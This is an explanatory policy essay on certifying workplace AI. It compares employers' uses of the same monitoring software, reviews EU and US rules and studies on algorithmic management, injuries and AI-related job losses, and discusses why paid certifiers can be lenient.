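Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and requires employers to tell applicants about the tool and the personal data it analyses. It doesn't require an audit, but courts may take an employer's own bias testing into account when someone sues for discrimination. A Connecticut hospital would therefore have good reason to test its own shortlists at the cut-off it actually uses.

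## Which harms at work depend on how the employer uses the system?

Suppose a warehouse in Ghent and another in Antwerp buy the same scheduling and monitoring software. It draws up the shifts, tells each worker which item to fetch next, and counts the items each person picks. In Ghent, managers use it to balance workloads, so when someone falls behind, the software sends the next heavy order to a colleague. In Antwerp, managers use it to set a quota of 180 items an hour and discipline people who miss it.

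| | Ghent | Antwerp |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Version 6 | Version 6 |
| Accuracy | Counts 99.5% of picks | Counts 99.5% of picks |
| Certificate | Voluntary certificate for version 6 | The same certificate |
| Pace | About 110 items an hour | At least 180 items an hour |
| Surveillance | Managers see totals for each team | A wall screen shows each person's rate, minute by minute |
| Appeal | A supervisor corrects wrong counts | None; two missed quotas in a week bring a written warning |
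| Risk of injury | About 880 picks in an eight-hour shift | At least 1,440 picks in an eight-hour shift |

The code, accuracy and certificate are the same in Antwerp and Ghent, but the same counting error has different effects. Someone in Antwerp who picks exactly 1,440 items in a shift gets credit for about 1,433, or 179 an hour, and so misses the quota. Few testers would worry about an error that small, and in Ghent it would make no difference.

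### Why the maker's assessment can't tell the warehouses apart

Like the CV tool, this software is high-risk under the AI Act, so its maker alone assesses it against its intended purpose. The maker might describe that purpose as "allocating warehouse tasks and monitoring performance", which fits both warehouses.

An assessor examines the software, its documentation and its intended purpose. These are the same for Ghent and Antwerp, so a consistent assessor has to reach the same verdict for both. But the harm differs, so calling the software safe for workers would be too generous to Antwerp, and calling it unsafe would be unfair to Ghent. Further tests of the software wouldn't help, because Antwerp's managers choose the quota after buying the software.

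The maker could narrow the intended purpose to balancing workloads and rule out discipline. Antwerp would then be using the software against its instructions, and the certificate clearly wouldn't cover that use. However, the maker would lose customers who want quotas. The maker could also remove the quota feature, but Antwerp's managers could still copy the counts into a spreadsheet and set a quota there.

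### What an assessor can require of the software

The assessment can still make a harmful use harder, or easier to prove afterwards. The instructions could state that the software misses one pick in 200 and doesn't account for an item's weight, so managers shouldn't discipline anyone over a small shortfall. The logs could record who changed the quota and when. After a shoulder injury, a labour inspector could then look up the pace the worker had to keep that month.

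The maker could also build limits into the software, such as excluding toilet breaks from idle time or setting a maximum quota. It is hard to choose one maximum for every customer, since handling 180 envelopes an hour is a very different job from handling 180 tins of paint.

Human oversight is the least settled of these requirements. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, using suitable interface tools. Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam, a Swedish union lawyer, finds it unclear how makers are supposed to achieve this (*Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union*, OnLabor, 2026). For the warehouse software, it might mean a screen that explains why the system recommends a warning, with a button to reject it. An assessor can check that the button works, but would have to visit Antwerp to find out whether supervisors have time to read the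 explanation, or get into trouble if they reject too many warnings.

Bastigkeit Ericstam also points out that a system's design affects how well employers can meet their own legal duties. In most EU countries, an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss someone, and will struggle to give one if the software produces a score without the reasons behind it.

### How common this kind of management is

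Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers at firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) gives the full results, and the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises them.

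The survey asked about 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers.

| Share of firms with at least one tool | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 tools | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructing workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counts as a user if it has a program that draws up shifts, even if the program contains no AI. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a later EU survey of small and medium-sized companies, including those somewhat above the usual size limit, which found that 42% used AI or algorithmic management. In the same survey, 36% named performance monitoring as a current use.

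Uses like Antwerp's seem to be less common than uses like Ghent's. Across the six countries in the OECD survey, 14% of firms had a tool for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance. But a manager can also sanction workers using a tool that only records working speed, so the share of firms that use tools for sanctions may be higher than 14%.

Most managers (60%) said these tools had improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them reported at least one problem. The most common problems were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), difficulty following the software's logic (27%) and inadequate protection of workers' health (27%). Managers don't work under the software's pick-rate checks themselves, so they may underestimate the effects on health.

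### Warehouse robots: fewer serious injuries, more minor ones

The best-known evidence on injuries comes from Amazon, which has some warehouses with robots and some without. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The study used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

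Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but not to absence. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the rise in non-severe injuries was especially sharp in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays.

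Whether robots reduced the total number of injuries depends on how common each kind was before. A 40% fall in severe injuries combined with a 77% rise in minor ones lowers the total only if severe injuries were originally more than about 1.9 times as common as minor ones (0.77 ÷ 0.40). A warehouse that started with 100 of each would end up with 60 severe and 177 minor injuries, raising the total from 200 to 237. Many people would still accept that change, since a broken leg is much worse than a sprained wrist.

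The definitions leave some doubt about the results because the same back injury may count as non-severe if a manager finds the person a seated job, but would count as severe if the warehouse sent them home. If Amazon offered lighter duties more often at its robotic warehouses, that would explain part of both results.

The robots take over the heavy lifting and long walks, which explains the fall in severe injuries. Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to a faster pace of work. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those who worked with robots found the job less exhausting, but some had to pick two or three times as many items as colleagues elsewhere. Some described burnout, and others said they would "zone out".

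An assessor could correctly certify that the robots never hit anyone, and the certificate would be consistent with both the 40% and the 77% figures. The robots make a faster pace possible, but the employer sets the target. A warehouse with the same robots and a lower target might keep most of the safety gain and avoid some of the strains, although the study did not test this.

### Are workers under algorithmic management less healthy?

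*The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) analyses telephone interviews with 27,242 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland. In spring 2022, interviewers asked the workers whether their organisation used digital devices to monitor them, to allocate their tasks or shifts automatically, or to have other people rate their performance. They also asked whether work had caused or worsened any of five health problems in the past year.

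The odds of reporting a given problem rose by 6% to 11% with each additional function, which is a small effect. For headaches and eyestrain, where the rise was 11%, someone with a 30% chance of reporting them under none of the three functions would have about a 37% chance under all three. Monitoring was the only function linked to all five problems.

These estimates are adjusted for other strains at work, including time pressure and lack of autonomy. The adjustment could make them too low, because monitoring may harm people by making them hurry. They could also be too high if employers are more likely to monitor jobs that were already unhealthy.

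The link with accidents and injuries varied by country and was statistically significant only in Greece and Sweden. The survey covered 29 countries, so the Greek result could easily be due to chance, but the Swedish result is too strong for chance to explain. Müller and colleagues suggest that national safety rules may explain the differences. If so, the harm would depend on what employers must do as well as on the software, but their study can't confirm that explanation.

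Another survey, in Sweden, also found more accidents among workers with greater exposure to algorithmic management. For *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025) questioned 978 drivers and warehouse workers. They scored each person's exposure from answers to 11 questions about automated instructions, surveillance, feedback and dismissal, with an extra question for drivers about how they drive.

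Highly exposed workers were 1.9 times as likely as workers with little or no exposure to have had an accident that led to sick leave (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0). They were also 2.1 times as likely to report severe psychological distress and 1.5 times as likely to have frequent muscle or joint pain. Among warehouse workers alone, the link between exposure and pain was not statistically significant.

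These effects are much larger than those in the European survey and are probably overestimates. Nilsson and colleagues recruited people through Facebook and Instagram, where workers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and only 84 people were in the high-exposure group. But logistics is one of the sectors where software controls the work most closely, so a stronger effect there is plausible.

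Neither study compared employers that used the same software differently, but a survey of British call centres comes a little closer. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, found that 81% of respondents in telecoms and finance faced constant voice recording, typically with software that judges the mood of the call. Union representatives said the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct the software's mistakes and staff could challenge their scores. The survey didn't measure injuries, but an appeal procedure like Ghent's seems to matter to the workers being scored.

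### Which rules reach the employer

Several EU rules apply to what the employer does, regardless of what the maker has declared. The table shows how they apply to Antwerp, a private company whose warehouse staff are ordinary employees.

| Rule | Employers it binds | Effect in Antwerp |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Those that use high-risk AI | Notice to staff, competent oversight, logs |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private ones | None |
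| AI Act, emotion recognition ban | All | No software that reads stress or anger from faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | All that process staff data | Limits on monitoring and on fully automated decisions |
| Directive 89/391/EEC on safety and health | Nearly all | A risk assessment that has to cover the pace of work |
| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | None |
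| Collective agreement | Those the agreement covers | Whatever the two sides negotiate, including the quota |

Article 26 requires employers to follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the maker and the authorities. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before starting to use the system.

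Employers must follow the maker's instructions, which connects the maker's assessment to the employer's conduct. If the instructions forbid automatic warnings, Antwerp breaks the law by sending them. But the maker writes the instructions and wants to sell to employers like Antwerp, so it has a reason not to forbid them.

In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape (2026) notes that the AI Act places fewer obligations on deployers than on providers. The duty to inform workers doesn't require their agreement, so the employer in Antwerp could put up a notice on Friday and start the quota on Monday. Under the EU's rule on AI training, as amended in July 2026, employers must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate AI systems, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

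Article 26 will apply to this software from 2 December 2027. The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market also covers the companies that use them, so Antwerp may owe its workers no notice under the Act if the maker released version 6 before that date and doesn't significantly change its design. The Act covers only AI, so it does not apply if Antwerp sets its quota with a simple formula in a spreadsheet, even though the pace may be just as harmful.

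Article 27 requires the closest thing to an official assessment of how a system is used. Before using a high-risk system, the deployer has to describe how it will use the system, how often and on whom, which harms to fundamental rights could follow, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the authorities of the results. Antwerp's managers would have to write down their quota and explain why there is no appeal.

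But the duty applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to assess software that monitors its nurses. A bank has to assess the system that scores its borrowers, but not the one that monitors its own staff. Article 27 therefore doesn't cover most private employers. The July amendment lets those it does cover reuse parts of any data protection assessment they have already done, and the AI Office has to supply a template questionnaire.

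**The ban on emotion recognition**, in force since February 2025, depends on where and why the software is used. A warehouse may not use a program that detects fear in its packers' faces, though an art gallery may use the same program on visitors. The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so software that infers mood from typed messages is probably outside the ban. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, and counting the items a worker picks is not emotion recognition.

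The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated even when a person takes part but has no real influence on the outcome. The same year, an Amsterdam court found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was merely symbolic. If a supervisor approved 60 dismissals in ten minutes, those decisions would probably count as automated too.

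Data protection law helps less with the quota itself. Labour law professors Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets. The employer in Antwerp could collect only the data it needs, explain every calculation, and still set a pace that injures people.

Directive 89/391/EEC, the EU's general law on safety at work from 1989, deals directly with the pace of work. Employers have to assess the risks to their workers and adapt the work to the individual, partly to reduce the effects of monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate". They must also consult workers about how new technology will affect working conditions. These duties apply whether or not the technology is AI.

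A weakness of relying on the employer's risk assessment is that there is no set figure for how fast is too fast. The employer does the assessment itself, much as the software's maker does, and may conclude that 180 items an hour is fine. But a labour inspector can visit the warehouse, watch people work and read the accident book, which is more than the maker's assessor would do. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic management an emerging challenge for occupational safety and health, so inspectors may need training before they ask to see the software's settings.

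**The Platform Work Directive** contains the most specific protections. It covers people who find work through food delivery, ride-hailing and similar apps. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), they gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Platforms must also assess whether their systems put the workers they employ at risk of accidents or psychological strain, and may not use the systems in ways that unduly pressure those workers.

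Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch, in *EU* (2026), was still urging governments to adopt the necessary laws. Even in countries that have adopted them, a courier employed by a delivery app has an explicit right not to face undue pressure from software, but a warehouse worker has to rely on the general safety law.

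Collective bargaining can settle the details that legislators leave open. A union in Antwerp could negotiate a maximum quota, a ban on using pick rates for discipline, and a right to appeal to a joint committee. The AI Act expressly allows collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does.

There is some evidence that giving workers a say helps. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, cites Nordic research that found less harm where workers had substantial influence over company decisions (*New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*). Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, describes an experiment in which workers, managers and works councils discussed the design of a new technology and agreed on designs that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Aloisi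 and De Stefano slightly overstate this result when they say that consultation preserved productivity, because the participants judged the likely effects and nobody measured output.

In the OECD survey, 63% of firms claimed to consult someone, but TUAC notes that they mainly consulted managers. Bargaining also does little for workers without a union.

### Where the EU's planned law stands

The European Commission wants to cover algorithmic management in a broader proposal called the Quality Jobs Act. It first consulted unions and employers' organisations in December 2025 and January 2026, and 34 of them replied. A second round ran from 20 July to 28 September (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The Commission's stated aims include making automated decisions more transparent and protecting workers from excessive monitoring.

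Pape writes that the European Parliament called for a directive on algorithmic management in December 2025. But Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reported on the day of the vote that Parliament had removed its call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right. This disagreement may not matter much now, because the Commission, in a reply to Parliament quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, repeated its commitment to respond to such requests with a legislative act once it had the results of the consultation.

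As of 9 December 2026, the Commission was due to publish a proposed EU law on 15 December, according to *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaked drafts would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities or monitor their cognitive state. Some versions would let member states allow exceptions, for example to track fatigue in high-risk jobs. Member states, in consultation with unions and employers, would also have to ensure that employers' use of algorithmic management is proportionate.

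The exceptions pose the same problem as the warehouse software. A headset that warns a crane driver who is falling asleep might be legal, but a manager who used it to rank drivers by concentration would break the law.

Workers are unlikely to gain new rights soon. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for writing it into national law came five years later. At the same pace, rules proposed in December 2026 would take effect around the end of 2031, four years after the high-risk rules for the warehouse software do.

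### Could a certifier assess the employer instead?

If the maker's certificate doesn't show how the Ghent and Antwerp warehouses differ, a certifier could visit both. It could read the software's settings and logs, compare quotas with injury records, and interview workers in private. This is plausible because certifiers already assess organisations that use AI under ISO/IEC 42001, and employers' safety procedures under another international standard, ISO 45001.

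In such a certificate, a certifier might truthfully state that between January and June the quota never exceeded 120 items an hour, and that supervisors reviewed all 80 proposed warnings and withdrew 30. A job applicant or a customer could learn more from that than from any certificate for version 6.

Injury figures would be less informative than they look. If a warehouse with 200 workers records ten injuries in a year, its underlying rate could be anywhere from about five to 18 a year (95% confidence interval). The certifier couldn't tell from one year's count whether a new quota had raised injuries by 50%. Workers may also hide minor injuries if they fear a warning, so the employer with the harshest discipline could record the fewest injuries.

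Managers can also change a quota in a minute. The software's logs would show whether managers in Antwerp had lowered it for the week of the audit, but Article 26 requires employers to keep logs for only six months, so an auditor who comes once a year might see only half the year's records. Jacobs and colleagues' objection to one-off inspections of learning systems applies at least as much to one-off inspections of employers. Auditors of clothing factories face much the same problem.

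Someone would also have to write the requirement. A certifier can check that a quota is below 120, but has no special authority to decide that 120 is acceptable. If the standard required only "a documented process for setting a reasonable pace", the employer in Antwerp could comply by documenting its process and still keep the quota at 180.

Unions want enforceable rights. The European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *Quality Jobs Act* (2025) asks for a directive that would make employers disclose how they use AI and involve unions in decisions about it, and would let workers challenge and overturn decisions made by AI. A certifier could confirm that Antwerp has an appeal procedure, but the workers would lose it if Antwerp left the scheme. Voluntary certification is a non-legislative measure, and in a July 2026 statement on the website of industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial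 unions, ETUC said such measures would not bring the change workers urgently need.

Employers' organisations have different worries. BusinessEurope's *Algorithmic management at work* (2023) asks legislators to assess carefully whether new EU law is needed, and discusses a code of ethical principles. In its reply to the first consultation, BusinessEurope (2026) argued that good jobs result from competitiveness. Pape adds that the organisation is sceptical of monitoring progress in job quality and opposes criteria that would rank some jobs above others. A voluntary certificate would suit employers who prefer codes to laws, but they would probably raise the same objections to a compulsory one that set a maximum pace of work as they do to legislation.

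Certifiers would gain a large new market, since most of the European firms in the OECD survey use at least one of these tools. Certifiers know how to audit procedures, but doctors, ergonomists and the pickers should judge whether a quota is humane. The employer would usually choose and pay the certifier, and could look for a more lenient one the next year.

Nearly 90% of the managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, software audits, risk assessments or a complaints channel. The OECD says more research is needed on whether these measures work. It would be sensible to find that out before requiring them for certification.

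The proposal looks better if employers and workers write the requirements together. A union and an employer could agree on a maximum pace of work and an appeal procedure, and appoint an auditor they both trust to check the logs every few months. The auditor would check the facts against a limit the workers had helped set, and the workers could enforce the agreement if the auditor found a breach.

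## Can a certificate cover job losses?

Suppose two companies in New York State, one in Buffalo and one in Albany, each employ 100 people to answer customers' calls. Each person handles 70 calls a day. Both companies buy the same AI system, which looks up the customer's account and drafts replies, and each person can now handle 100 calls a day. The Buffalo company still gets 7,000 calls a day, so it needs only 70 people and cuts 30 jobs. The Albany company keeps all its staff and answers 10,000 calls a day.

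A certificate for this system would be voluntary, even in Europe, because ordinary customer service isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A certifier could truthfully state for both companies that people in a trial handled 43% more calls with the system, but nobody in either office could tell from that whether they were about to lose their job.

### What would have happened without the system?

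Buffalo's managers chose to cut the 30 posts. They could have extended their opening hours instead, or reduced staff gradually by not replacing people who left. When the maker and its certifier assess the system, they can't know which option managers will choose, just as they can't know the quota in the Antwerp warehouse.

Even afterwards, counting the jobs lost means estimating what would have happened without the system. Buffalo might have moved the same 30 posts to a cheaper call centre abroad, in which case the system made little difference to its staff. Albany laid nobody off, but its effect on jobs depends on where its extra 3,000 calls a day came from.

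| Without the system, the 3,000 calls would have gone | Jobs lost because Albany bought it |
|---|---|
| Unanswered | None |
| To new staff in Albany | 43 people never hired |
| To a rival that doesn't use the system | 43 posts at the rival |

In the last two cases, Albany's purchase caused more job losses than Buffalo's. In all three cases, an auditor who visited Albany would find 100 people at their desks.

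### When the whole industry buys it

Suppose 200 companies like these employ 20,000 people between them, and all of them buy the system. If the number of calls stays the same, 14,000 people can answer them and 6,000 jobs disappear. If cheaper service leads customers to call 20% more often, 3,200 jobs disappear. Calls would have to rise by 43% to save every job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity can raise or reduce employment, depending partly on how much more of the product people want.

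An industry can't grow by 43% the way one company can, by taking customers from its rivals. The people who lose their jobs are also worse off when all the companies adopt the system at once. If Buffalo is the only buyer, its 30 former employees can apply to other call centres, but if all 200 companies cut staff, those 30 people compete with thousands of others for fewer posts. So the effect of the same version of the system could change completely within a year of certification.

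A certifier would also need a limit on how many jobs a product may displace. Engineers have target failure rates for robot arms, and auditors of hiring tools at least have the four-fifths rule, but there is no accepted limit for job losses. Most labour-saving machines, including the automatic telephone exchange, would exceed a limit of zero. Justifying a limit of 10% would require weighing the lost jobs against shorter waits and lower prices for customers.

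A certificate covering job losses would also have to specify which new jobs count. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction. Many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and an electrician's job in Louisiana is little help to a call handler laid off in Buffalo.

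### What national statistics show

Economists have far more data than any certifier would, and they still can't say how many jobs AI has cost.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a research organisation, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds retraining, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It extends the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in US white-collar jobs to the present. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that this trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. The researchers say the gap comes from employers never hiring these workers, rather than from layoffs.

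The size of this gap depends heavily on the trend line. There would be no gap if, for reasons unrelated to AI, white-collar jobs would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than the trend line after 2019. The researchers mention two such reasons, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their figures on job adverts point more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of adverts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has interests on both sides of the question, since it runs retraining programmes and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

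Goldman Sachs's economists also counted layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, and found 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Buffalo's 30 posts would be in the total if it blamed AI in its press release, but Albany would add nothing even if it had stopped hiring. Goldman's model, which estimates the net effect in industries affected by AI, put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

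Companies' explanations also change quickly. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI's effect on jobs is unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months, so the count probably depends a good deal on which companies announced cuts and how they explained them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, which makes the cause even harder to identify. If Buffalo bought the system in 2026 and cut the posts in a recession two years later, it could truthfully attribute the cuts to either the system or the recession.

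### Why payroll and registry studies disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll firm ADP rather than companies' explanations. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of employers from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks, then compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

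Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds a relative decline in a national survey, although the number of young people in exposed jobs was nearly unchanged.

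The gap in the payroll data comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, find no widespread job losses across the economy. They say they can't yet tell definitively whether AI caused the gap. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes interest rates a less likely explanation. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before generative AI.

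The payroll study classifies people by occupation, so it can't distinguish a call centre that bought an AI system from one that didn't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) makes that distinction in Denmark. It links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including customer support, to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. It then compares changes in outcomes between chatbot users and non-users, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't.

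The differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots were not driving the fall.

This is good evidence against the simplest account, in which a company adopts a chatbot and promptly stops hiring beginners. But the data stop two years after ChatGPT's launch, and AI can now do much more of a call handler's work. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also mislead when the two compete. If Albany took its extra calls from a rival, Albany's staff would stay at 100 while the rival lost 43 people, and the system would appear to protect jobs.

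An American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found the opposite. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), companies that adopted AI cut junior employment relative to senior employment, mostly by hiring fewer juniors. The findings may differ partly because the studies define adopters differently. The American study identified adopters by AI skills listed in job adverts, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts show who uses a chatbot.

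Studies that find no effect can also be too imprecise to be reassuring. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement*, re-estimated two American comparisons that had found no clear decline. American workers say generative AI saves them about 2% of their working hours, so the total effect would have been small even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts. In one comparison, the data were compatible with losing up to about 0.39% of jobs for each 1% of working time spent using AI. Turning all the saved time into cuts would eliminate about 0.36% of jobs on the same measure, so the data can't rule that out.

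Estimates can also overstate job losses. If a Buffalo call handler becomes a bus driver, employment falls by one in an exposed occupation and rises by one in a less exposed one, so the gap between the two widens by two even though only one person changed jobs. Meng and Chen add that similar relative declines appeared during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI.

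A certifier in Buffalo would have one company's staff records and nothing to compare them with.

### Certifying consultation, notice and retraining

A scheme could avoid having to decide what caused the job losses by certifying what an employer does for its staff. A certifier might truthfully state that Buffalo's managers met staff representatives four times before they bought the system, gave the 30 people 90 days' notice, and paid for 24 of them to retrain. These steps are worthwhile, and consultation might even save some jobs, for example if call handlers pointed out that the system was no use for complaints.

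But Buffalo could take every step and still cut all 30 posts, and any certificate for procedures has the same weakness. The certifier could also record that 18 of the 30 workers had a new job six months later, but in a town with plenty of vacancies they might have found one without the course.

More importantly, these steps help only people who already have a job. A 22-year-old whom Albany would otherwise have hired has no notice period and no representative at the meetings. If employers are mainly cutting back on hiring, as the payroll study and the Burning Glass report suggest, a certificate for consultation and retraining would not address most of the effect on employment.

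What triggers the duty also matters. According to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, a 2025 proposal in New York would require employers that lay people off because of AI to give them access to training. That gives employers a reason to name another cause. Requiring the same training after every mass layoff would avoid this problem and also benefit people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

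An impact assessment before the purchase could cover hiring as well. Buffalo would have to write down how many jobs it expected to cut and how many vacancies it would leave unfilled, and its staff could challenge the plan. (The AI Act's impact assessment concerns fundamental rights, and most private employers are exempt.) One company's forecast can't account for what its rivals will do, but an authority that collected 200 forecasts might foresee the 6,000 job losses. The forecasts would be reliable only if companies were candid, and a company planning unpopular cuts might write that it had not decided yet.

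### Layoff notices and reporting laws

American employers often have to warn the authorities before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a question on whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, according to the National Law Review, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs among them.

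Companies were publicly attributing many job cuts to AI, so it seems unlikely that AI had nothing to do with any of these layoffs. An employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) blames the discrepancy on a lack of clear guidance about what counts as an AI-related layoff.

Buffalo might not have to file a notice. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, explain that a mass layoff requires notice if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least 33% of the site, or at least 250 employees whatever their share. Buffalo is cutting 30% of its site, which would leave it three posts short of the threshold unless the cut also counted as a closure. If all 200 companies made the same cut, 6,000 posts could disappear without notice.

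Other states are following New York. California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that will make employers disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. It takes effect in 2027, and Giella reports that the state will publish quarterly totals. But *Littler's California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the coverage thresholds and penalties unchanged. Connecticut has required layoff notices to address the role of AI since October.

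At the federal level, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed that companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. One sponsor of the House version says it would also provide data on changes in hiring, which would help fill the largest gap in the state laws.

Most of these rules still ask employers to judge the cause of their own layoffs. It would probably work better to ask for facts: how many people they employ in each occupation, how many they hired, and when they started using AI. Researchers could then compare employers much as Humlum and Vestergaard did. Meng and Chen similarly recommend publishing the hours people spend using AI in each occupation alongside the employment figures. Such reports wouldn't directly save jobs, but they could guide retraining programmes and policy, which is the purpose set out in a New York State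 Senate bill.

### Help that doesn't depend on the cause

Someone who can't find work in Buffalo needs help whether the cause is AI or high interest rates, and labour-market policy can provide it without determining the cause. RAISE US has more than $500 million for new forms of education and training, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and Boak reports that it is also exploring tax changes to keep people in work. A programme with more applicants than places could allocate the places by lottery and check whether the people who got one found jobs sooner than those who didn't. The result would be much better evidence of whether the training works than a certificate confirming that a course took place.

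Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown describe his proposal to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. These jobs could help a 22-year-old who was never hired and so would never get a layoff notice.

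How long such programmes should last still depends on the cause. If high interest rates explain most of the 1.5 million missing jobs, many should return when rates fall, and temporary help may be enough. If AI explains most of them, the people who would have filled those jobs may need a different career.

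## How far can certifiers and their marks be trusted?

Certifiers sometimes approve products and workplaces that would have failed a careful check. The CV tool's maker could buy a bias certificate from a firm that tests the tool for a month, or from one that spends an afternoon reading its documentation. The hospital's personnel manager might see much the same seal either way.

### The company picks and pays its certifier

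The company being assessed usually pays the certifier, and a certifier that fails too many customers may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants next year's contract may accept a doubtful explanation.

Being able to choose can mislead buyers even if every certifier is honest. Suppose the CV tool is poor, and each certifier has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the company tries five certifiers and publishes only a favourable result, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. (The chance is lower if the certifiers use similar tests and so make similar mistakes.)

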